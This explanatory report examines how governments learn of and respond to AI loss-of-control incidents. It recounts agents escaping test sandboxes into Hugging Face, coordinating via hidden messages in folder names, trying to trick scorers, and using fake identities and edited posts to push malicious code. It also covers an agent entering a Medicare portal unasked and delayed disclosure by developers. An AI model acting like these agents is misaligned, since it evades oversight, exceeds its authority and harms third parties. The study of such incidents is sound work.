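# How political leaders reason during AI loss-of-control incidents

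## What a loss-of-control incident is, and who in government decides

A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it. The system is usually an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line. So far, the organisations running such systems have mostly dealt with these events themselves. If the harm began to spread, say from one company's servers to a payment network or a power grid, a minister or head of government would have to decide what was happening, whom to believe and what to do, probably before anyone fully understood the system. No head of government is publicly known to have faced a catastrophic incident of this kind, so any account of how leaders would reason rests on indirect evidence.

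### Degrees of lost control

People use "loss of control" for very different events. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments started at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, classes it as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. The report series reserves the term for severe cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower bar, which is met when people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

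Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, discuss a case that shows how much these definitions differ. A coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This counts as a loss of control under the European wording, since nobody could reliably direct the system, but not under that of the *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 edition, because regaining control was simple.

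Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain; the wiped database would presumably count. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. An example would be an AI system that set off electricity blackouts across the United States. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

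Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took this figure, adjusted for inflation, from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies judged that a cyberattack on data became a national-level event once it cost $1 billion. The agencies set a threshold of $100 million for attacks on physical infrastructure and for floods and earthquakes, so Stix and colleagues chose the highest threshold available. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. The lowest estimate was roughly $30 billion, so all the scenarios that researchers have worked out in detail are well above the line. The incidents of 2026 appear to fall below it.

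Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for how bad an event is and how hard it is to stop, which is a weakness for anyone deciding in a hurry. They think the two roughly coincide in their 12 scenarios, and perhaps they do, but they may not in the first hours of a real incident. An agent that had copied itself to servers nobody could find might have cost almost nothing by the first evening, and still nobody could recall it. Whether an action was unauthorised and whether anyone can undo it are separate questions, and officials can't settle either from the financial losses so far.

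### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents could reach one shared service, Artifactory, to fetch software packages.

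According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon began to use the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through it, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused a complete Artifactory outage. OpenAI then discovered that someone or something had gained administrator privileges on the service, took it offline, closed the routes it knew of, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not yet realize that agents had been communicating with one another.

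On 8 July agents rebuilt the message board by hiding messages in folder names, and they found new ways onto the internet. Two days later one of them found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. On 11 July an agent uploaded a doctored dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential credentials, and later that day agents were running their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents up to that point.

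No person had told the agents to attack anyone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for clues about the automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to get round, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

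The three investigators come from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. They took no payment from OpenAI and read over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on site, OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published, and their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own report. The evidence about the company's internal response therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

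That response is the part a government would have cared about. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. An alert set off the investigation only on 19 July, and a day later investigators matched credentials in the agents' files with ones Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If a minister had called OpenAI on 17 July to ask whether its agents were responsible, the company would probably have given an honest but wrong answer.

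The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products, but the agents took a private file from at least one Hugging Face user.

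OpenAI took longer to contain the agents, meaning to stop them from operating or spreading, than the agents had taken to break in. The company began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July, halted all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. On Apollo's scale this was a deviation, because OpenAI's account gives no indication of losses near $1.4 billion, although the incident fits the "easy to contain" half of the definition less well.

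### The AI Security Institute's test runs

A government also lost control of agents that month. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British state, was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran 122 tests across seven models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were not independent events.

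That agent was trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

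On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had started up to three days earlier, and the alert came from general monitoring because nobody had built monitoring to watch the tests as they ran. The maintainer had refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it concedes that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on someone being alert.

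Strictly speaking, nothing escaped, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also arranged for the developers' filters against hacking to be switched off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. These conditions explain only part of what happened, since agents behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also cannot say how far the agent's reasoning treated the situation as a fictional test. It is therefore debatable whether either July incident was a "crisis". In both, technical staff were the ones who stopped the activity.

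### Who decides when it gets worse

*The Amber Book* (2025), published by the UK government, sets out when ministers take over in an emergency. It describes one procedure for every kind of emergency, with three levels. Local responders such as the emergency services and councils handle most events. When an emergency needs national coordination, a lead government department takes charge, normally the one responsible for policy on that risk. The most serious cases go to COBR, the central government's arrangement for coordinating its response, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.

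The handbook contains escalation thresholds, which are conditions agreed in advance for moving an event up a level. COBR is for emergencies that have consequences across the nation and several sectors, or that are too big for the lead department to coordinate. The thresholds also cover a rare or unique event that "differs substantially from existing planning assumptions", and one that attracts intense interest from Parliament and the media. They are indicative and have no numbers. A loss-of-control incident could plausibly meet the last two conditions while the damage was still slight, so someone would have to judge whether novelty alone was enough to involve COBR.

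The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, advises the Prime Minister's Office on whether to convene COBR. Officials normally meet before ministers do, typically under the Cabinet Secretary (the most senior civil servant) or the National Security Adviser, to identify what ministers will need to consider. The prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the secretary of state of the lead department may chair the ministerial meeting. Membership depends on the subject, and the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser attends when ministers need scientific advice. A ministerial COBR is formally a Cabinet committee, so its decisions bind the whole government.

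The lead minister, who is either the prime minister or someone to whom the prime minister has delegated authority, has overall responsibility for the response. The minister's principal adviser is a senior official called the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner, who must ensure that decisions are timely and based on accurate information.

A British crisis can run for some time without the head of government deciding much about its substance. However, the prime minister or the Prime Minister's Office decides whether COBR meets, which department leads if that is unclear, when a major decision should go to the full Cabinet, and which committees should take over if the crisis drags on. Choosing the lead department could be awkward in an AI incident. The UK government gives the example of a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder, and a hacking incident that turned into a power cut would raise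 the same problem. If the crisis grew to involve the whole of government, the Cabinet Office would lead, and the prime minister would be expected to chair the committee that sets strategy in the long phase after the first emergency.

Officials assemble a common picture of events, plan for contingencies, coordinate departments and carry out what ministers agree. Ministers in COBR decide on the aims of the response, the use of legal powers, statements to Parliament and dealings with other countries. If AI incidents were handled the same way, technical staff would isolate a compromised machine themselves, as at AISI. Ministers, and very likely the prime minister, would decide whether to disconnect a region's networks or ask another government to shut down a data centre.

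The nearest US equivalent to COBR is the principals committee of the National Security Council. Its members are the cabinet-level officials responsible for national security, including the secretaries of state and defence, and the president's national security adviser usually chairs it. Their deputies generally work through an issue beforehand. The principals settle what they can and advise the president on the rest. Each president decides who sits on the committee and how much to use it, and its members cannot bind the president in the way that a ministerial COBR binds the British government. A single leader's reasoning may therefore matter more in Washington than in London, though in both capitals the leader works from options that others have already narrowed.

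### Rehearsals and other evidence

Governments practise for such decisions in tabletop exercises, where participants play the decision-makers in an invented crisis without taking any real action. The organisers write the scenario and divide it into stages, known as turns. In the first turn, the players might learn only that hospital computers are failing in two cities. They discuss what to do, and then the organisers give them new information, perhaps that the failures have spread abroad or that a developer suspects its own agent of causing them. The players must respond again, with their earlier decisions still in force. Afterwards, everyone discusses what happened. The exercise can expose gaps in a plan, such as two departments each expecting the other to lead. It also lets observers hear officials argue, which real cabinet meetings do not.

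There are four kinds of evidence on how leaders would reason about a loss of control: exercises, real incidents, older emergencies and fiction. In exercises, the players know nobody will get hurt. Real incidents avoid that problem, but those on the public record have been small, and the fullest accounts come from the organisations whose agents misbehaved. Older emergencies, such as nuclear accidents and pandemics, show heads of government making decisions with lives at stake. An important limit to the comparison is that an AI might edit its earlier messages when someone grows suspicious, which a reactor or a virus can't do. For decades, novels and films have shown presidents and prime ministers facing rogue machines, and some real leaders have read or watched them, but the writer decides in advance which adviser will turn out to be right.

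## What leaders are told, and by whom

News of an AI incident reaches a prime minister through a long chain of people. Someone at the developer has to find the agent's actions in its logs, decide they matter, and decide to tell somebody outside the company. Someone in a government agency then has to read the message, check it and pass it up, and officials have to turn it into a briefing. One incident in 2026 went through all these steps, and much of the paperwork is now public. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal on 18 June, and the prime minister's office heard about it 93 days later.

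### Inside the developer

A developer's logs record almost everything an agent does, which is far more than people can read. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching the records of earlier runs for other misbehaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had about 50 petabytes of data to review and was using its own models to help, on around 7,000 dedicated processors costing more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expected the work to take several months, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026).

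A developer can hold a complete record of an incident and not know that it happened. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) describes incidents involving the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission that happened without OpenAI's knowledge. What a minister eventually hears depends on what the company thought to search for and how well its models searched. Nobody further up the reporting chain can easily check the quality of that search.

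Once staff notice a problem, someone senior has to agree that it is one. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no extra security measures followed. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, but the employees are anonymous and the account is largely theirs. Still, it shows a motive for delay. The staff who work most closely with the logs usually can't stop a test or call a government, and the executives who can also have a release date to meet.

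Employees also told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. A head of government who wants answers will normally phone the chief executive, who can make a promise but may know little more about the incident than the caller.

The company then has to decide whether to tell anyone. In early September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, which the agents had been using as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later, after press coverage (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It admitted it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised rules for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI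 to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

Those rules appeared on 16 September with six incident reports. The Australian breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* attributes the omission to a "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties, which exists for security reasons. Publishing details of a security flaw before its owner has fixed it makes it easier for others to exploit, which is a good reason to delay telling the public but not the owner.

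### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Researchers use Medicare's statistics portal to look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal and found a way in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

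OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. The company then waited another four weeks, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". During those weeks, on 1 September, Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the breach did not come up. Altman may not have known about it, which would fit what OpenAI's employees said about his role in security.

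At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to draft parts of the five-paragraph email, although people checked the final version. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", then explained that one of its models had used the flaw to read parts of internal files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file on the server. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing.

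So the first message contained the important facts. OpenAI's mistakes were mainly in where it sent the message and how it framed it. A notice that leads with a software flaw looks like the routine reports such an inbox exists to collect, but the alarming part was that a foreign company's agent had already got in through the flaw without anyone asking it to. OpenAI had other people it could have written to, since emails released under freedom of information law by Australia's industry department (DISR, 2026) show an OpenAI representative sending federal officials draft publicity for a launch event in December 2025.

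The Australian government then added delays of its own. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff opened the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday the cybersecurity team began testing whether the flaw was real, and the agency's security chief gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw, and the agency alerted the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the flaw only nine days after the email.

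The technical staff acted roughly as they should by verifying the claim before spreading it. The agency also had a less flattering incentive not to report a breach, because doing so would reveal its own weak defences. A 2024 audit had already judged its procedures for handling such incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*, though a general audit from two years earlier can't explain the handling of one email. The agency was checking whether the flaw existed, but a minister would have wanted to know at once that OpenAI claimed its agent had broken in, even with a warning that nobody had confirmed it.

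Even after ministers heard about the breach, they relied on OpenAI for the details. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. The public heard two days later. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

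Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 55 days. OpenAI then kept it to itself for another 29, bringing the delay to the 84 days that Australian ministers complained about. The government took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office.

### What ministers said and did

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly when he announced the breach. He had spoken to Altman and expressed "extreme concern". He told reporters that OpenAI had taken far too long and that an email to a public mailbox was an unacceptable way to notify a government. He said Altman had conceded that the company's protocols were not good enough. Albanese also ordered investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

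Marles, who was acting prime minister, compared the information to something behind a fence that was not particularly high, and said the agent had climbed over it without anyone asking it to. He called the impact "relatively minor" but said the government took the matter very seriously. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister's department led a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents, and that the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a separate forensic investigation. Gallagher asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected site, and the government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

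Ministers were reassuring the public before the facts were established. Albanese named three other websites that the agent might have interacted with, and Marles said that those interactions appeared entirely normal. Within two weeks OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. Albanese also mentioned a claim by Services Australia that the agent had written files to an internal server, and treated it as still under investigation. OpenAI had already admitted, in its email two weeks earlier, to creating a file there. Perhaps investigators wanted to confirm this independently, which would be sensible, but it's also possible that the admission never reached Albanese.

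On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to come. Kwon opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The company would now notify affected parties immediately, give regular updates, and search its records back to November 2025. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind.

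Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. This was perhaps the most important admission of the hearing, because Australia's information came from a company that had searched for its own agents' misconduct under pressure from a different scandal, and then admitted it.

On 10 November Albanese released 18 recommendations from the rapid review and accepted all of them, but not the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the main ones: the government should "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, explore legal protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses, and consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by its model. Albanese also promised a new AI safety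 regulator, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that none of this yet obliges developers to report anything. Albanese said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would set out a proper way to notify the government. The length of the reporting period remained unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the June breach. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not mean they found that no crime took place.

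### Kan and TEPCO at Fukushima

Albanese complained about a company after the danger had passed, but in March 2011 Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, had to decide whether to believe one while reactors were melting down. On 11 March a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Early the next morning TEPCO asked to vent steam from reactor 1, which would release some radioactive material but might keep the containment vessel from bursting. The government agreed, but hours passed without any venting, and TEPCO's representatives in the prime minister's office could not tell Kan why.

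Venting was delayed because workers had to open valves by hand, in the dark and in high radiation. Kan flew to the plant by helicopter, arrived shortly after seven in the morning and stayed for less than an hour. The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, told him that the staff would vent the reactor even at the risk of their lives, and Kan left with more trust in Yoshida than in the company's head office. Workers set out for the valves about an hour after he left.

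That evening, Kan was asking his advisers about the risks of cooling the reactor with seawater, unaware that Yoshida's crew had already started. A TEPCO executive in the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because Kan had not yet approved it, though Kan had not ordered a halt. Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping, then announced a halt so that head office would think he had complied. For a while, neither Kan nor TEPCO's headquarters knew what was happening at the reactor.

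In the early hours of 15 March, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, phoned ministers about withdrawing staff from the plant, and they understood him to mean everyone. Kan summoned Shimizu, who said he had not meant that. Kan then went to TEPCO's headquarters at about half past five, where he told the staff that abandoning the plant was out of the question and set up a joint government-company response office in the building.

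The Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission, which reported in July 2012, concluded that Kan's visit to the plant took up the time of the people dealing with the reactors and confused the chain of command. It also doubted that he had prevented a withdrawal on 15 March, because it found no sign that TEPCO had decided to abandon the plant. It blamed Shimizu for failing to say clearly what he meant. The government's own investigation committee, under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, likewise thought that a prime minister should not take personal charge of work on site.

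A private inquiry organised by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi also criticised Kan's micromanagement, but gave him much more credit for the morning of 15 March. Funabashi thought Kan had saved the country by marching into TEPCO and demanding that it not give up. This judgement depends heavily on what TEPCO would otherwise have done, and the parliamentary commission's evidence on that point seems stronger.

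A better defence of the second visit, which doesn't depend on the withdrawal, is that it gave the government direct access to information from the plant. TEPCO's headquarters had a video link to the plant, and the prime minister's office did not. Hatamura's committee criticised the nuclear regulator for never thinking to send staff to the headquarters to gather information. Once Kan had put officials there, they could hear the plant's reports directly. The joint office gave the government a lasting source of information that did not pass through TEPCO's spokesmen, whereas Kan's helicopter trip had given him only a single conversation and was some burden on the people he spoke to. The office would have been more useful if it had been set up on the first day, and someone other than the prime minister could have done it.

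This remedy would be harder to copy in an AI incident. TEPCO was a Japanese company under Japanese regulation, and its headquarters were a short drive from Kan's office. Albanese could phone Altman, but he had no obvious power to station Australian officials at OpenAI in San Francisco.

### Duties to report

Governments can instead require developers to report incidents. Applying the three most relevant sets of rules to the Medicare breach shows how much they would have helped.

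California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice gives deadlines that range from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

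The times in the table run from 12 August, by which date OpenAI had certainly recorded the breach, and are calculated as if each rule had applied.

| Rules | In effect from | Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | 27 August | 70 |
| EU code of practice | 2 August 2025 (AI Act duty) | 5 days | 17 August | 60 |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | 58 |
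| What OpenAI did | | | 10 September | 84 |

Even on this generous assumption, the strictest deadline would have saved 26 days out of 84. In practice, probably none of the three deadlines would have saved even a day. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. An agent that reads health statistics falls well short of that. New York's law largely follows California's definition and was not yet in effect. The European rules come closest to covering the incident because they name cyberattacks, but the agent ran on an internal model and the affected server was in Australia, so OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not apply.

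The reports would also have gone to foreign authorities. California's emergency office may pass its reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and the European reports go to the EU's AI Office. Neither system requires anyone to tell the Australian government. A country without its own reporting rule would have to rely on a foreign regulator to understand the report and choose to share it.

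A deadline that starts at discovery also does nothing about the 55 days before OpenAI noticed. It may even lengthen such delays, since a company that searches its logs less thoroughly will have less to report. This is the best argument for the legal protection that the Australian review suggested, which would make it less risky for companies to look for trouble. A duty to monitor agents while they run would address the problem more directly. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists safety controls at every stage of a model's development among the obligations Australia is considering, and these could include such monitoring.

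Very short deadlines also have drawbacks, because early reports will often be wrong and an agency that receives hundreds of them may miss the serious one. Services Australia had a similar problem when OpenAI's email arrived in an inbox that also received hoaxes. But a minister can act on an unconfirmed report, if only by asking the developer for a briefing that week. Specifying exactly who must receive the report would also help. Services Australia had a cybersecurity centre with analysts on duty around the clock, but OpenAI's email sat for a day and a half in an inbox they were not watching.

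## Deciding that an incident is a crisis

When news of an AI incident reaches ministers, they must first decide whether it is a crisis, because that determines who works on it. In Britain, an event too small for COBR stays with local responders or a single department. Officials who know about a computer failure at a hospital may then never speak to those who know about a similar failure at a bank.

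Early harm usually comes as a series of small problems that each look like an ordinary fault. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff dealt with a monitoring alert and then an outage of a shared service, but didn't realise from either that hundreds of agents were cooperating. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects such faults to become routine. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for catching errors. Jackson predicts "normal AI accidents" for the same reason, and his examples include agents that wiped a company's code or leaked sensitive information. Some accidents could cost billions of dollars and still fall well short of a national catastrophe. If he's right, officials will see so many minor failures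 that they will struggle to spot the start of a serious one.

*Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, similarly warns against expecting obvious warning signs in severe cases. It describes how such cases develop by borrowing Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly".

Declaring a crisis is also politically risky. The announcement can frighten the public and lead people to ask why the government let things get so bad. A minister who hopes the trouble will pass therefore has a reason to wait for another report before declaring a crisis.

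### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how senior officials in three tabletop exercises decided whether an incident was a crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and published the findings on 1 July 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members.

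The scenario centred on FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government could put pressure on the developer. In the second, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. This model was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints, and putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would not stop people from using it.

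The players spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. They had no clear triggers for treating AI-enabled attacks as a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. There is no natural threshold, since governments and companies suffer cyberattacks every day and a sudden increase might be normal variation. National agencies also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so the players couldn't work out which attacks mattered most.

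Some of that debate was probably useful, because a cabinet that never asks what it is facing may respond to the wrong thing. But the players also had to decide how much damage should count as a crisis, which does not depend on the details of any incident. Ministers could have agreed on that threshold months earlier, when they had time to think and no company's fate depended on the answer. Participants therefore listed escalation thresholds among their priorities for preparation.

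FlowGPT's political standing made the judgement harder. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted, and accepting the economic cost of acting against a strategic asset. The players were understandably reluctant, and this could also affect how they read the evidence. Ministers have a motive to find the attacks less alarming if calling them a crisis obliges them to restrain their own national champion. Agreeing on a threshold before anyone knows which company will be involved would give them less room to play down the evidence. State backing can also help, since Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers.

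The other discussions covered what to do after recognising the danger. The players had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves and had to rely on what its developer volunteered. They considered restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses. They also debated whether to share threat intelligence with only a few trusted allies or more broadly, perhaps even with potential adversaries. Some saw the crisis as a chance to secure funding and political support for lasting preparations.

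Besides thresholds, they wanted reviews of cyber defences, technical staff who could evaluate AI risks independently, and regular information from developers. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. They also wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiating them during the crisis took too long.

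The scenario involved criminal misuse rather than loss of control. FlowGPT did what its users asked, and the danger came from the users. Police could in principle arrest them, and the developer could close their accounts. In a loss-of-control incident there may be no criminal to find, and ministers would want to know whether anyone could still stop the system. Players in the exercises did not face that question in that form.

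The lack of thresholds, the missing baseline and the dependence on the developer would carry over to a loss-of-control incident, since none of them depends on why the model is doing harm. The debate about what was happening would probably take longer, because an agent that exceeds its instructions looks at first like faulty software, while criminals attacking a country are recognisably a threat. A government might also be more reluctant to act against a national champion, because it couldn't blame the harm on criminals misusing a good product.

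### What a threshold should contain

A year before the European exercises were published, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate risks. Governments and developers had no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers adopt a shared definition and detection criteria, and that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control over significant resources before anyone noticed, so a threshold based on serious damage could trigger the response too late.

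Several laws now contain thresholds, though these mostly determine when a developer must file a report. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how well such rules would catch real incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The only case they classified as loss of control, in which an autonomous agent pursued a misaligned strategy, was one of the two that warranted an alert. The test was small, and the same people chose the cases and designed the criteria, but it exposed some flaws in existing rules.

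A flaw in most rules is that they apply only after harm is confirmed. Gomez and colleagues prefer the World Health Organization's approach, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They think an AI incident should be treated the same way when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Their list of automatic triggers includes a developer losing control of a model.

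The rules also assess each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes banks and other financial firms add together computer failures with the same root cause. The financial rules also set thresholds low enough to be practical, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. California's AI law sets much higher thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

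Gomez and colleagues point out that financial firms monitor constant harms, such as fraud, by watching for an abnormal change in the rate. This approach might have helped the players in the FlowGPT exercises. Once somebody had measured the normal level of attacks, the players could have asked whether attacks had risen beyond a level agreed in advance.

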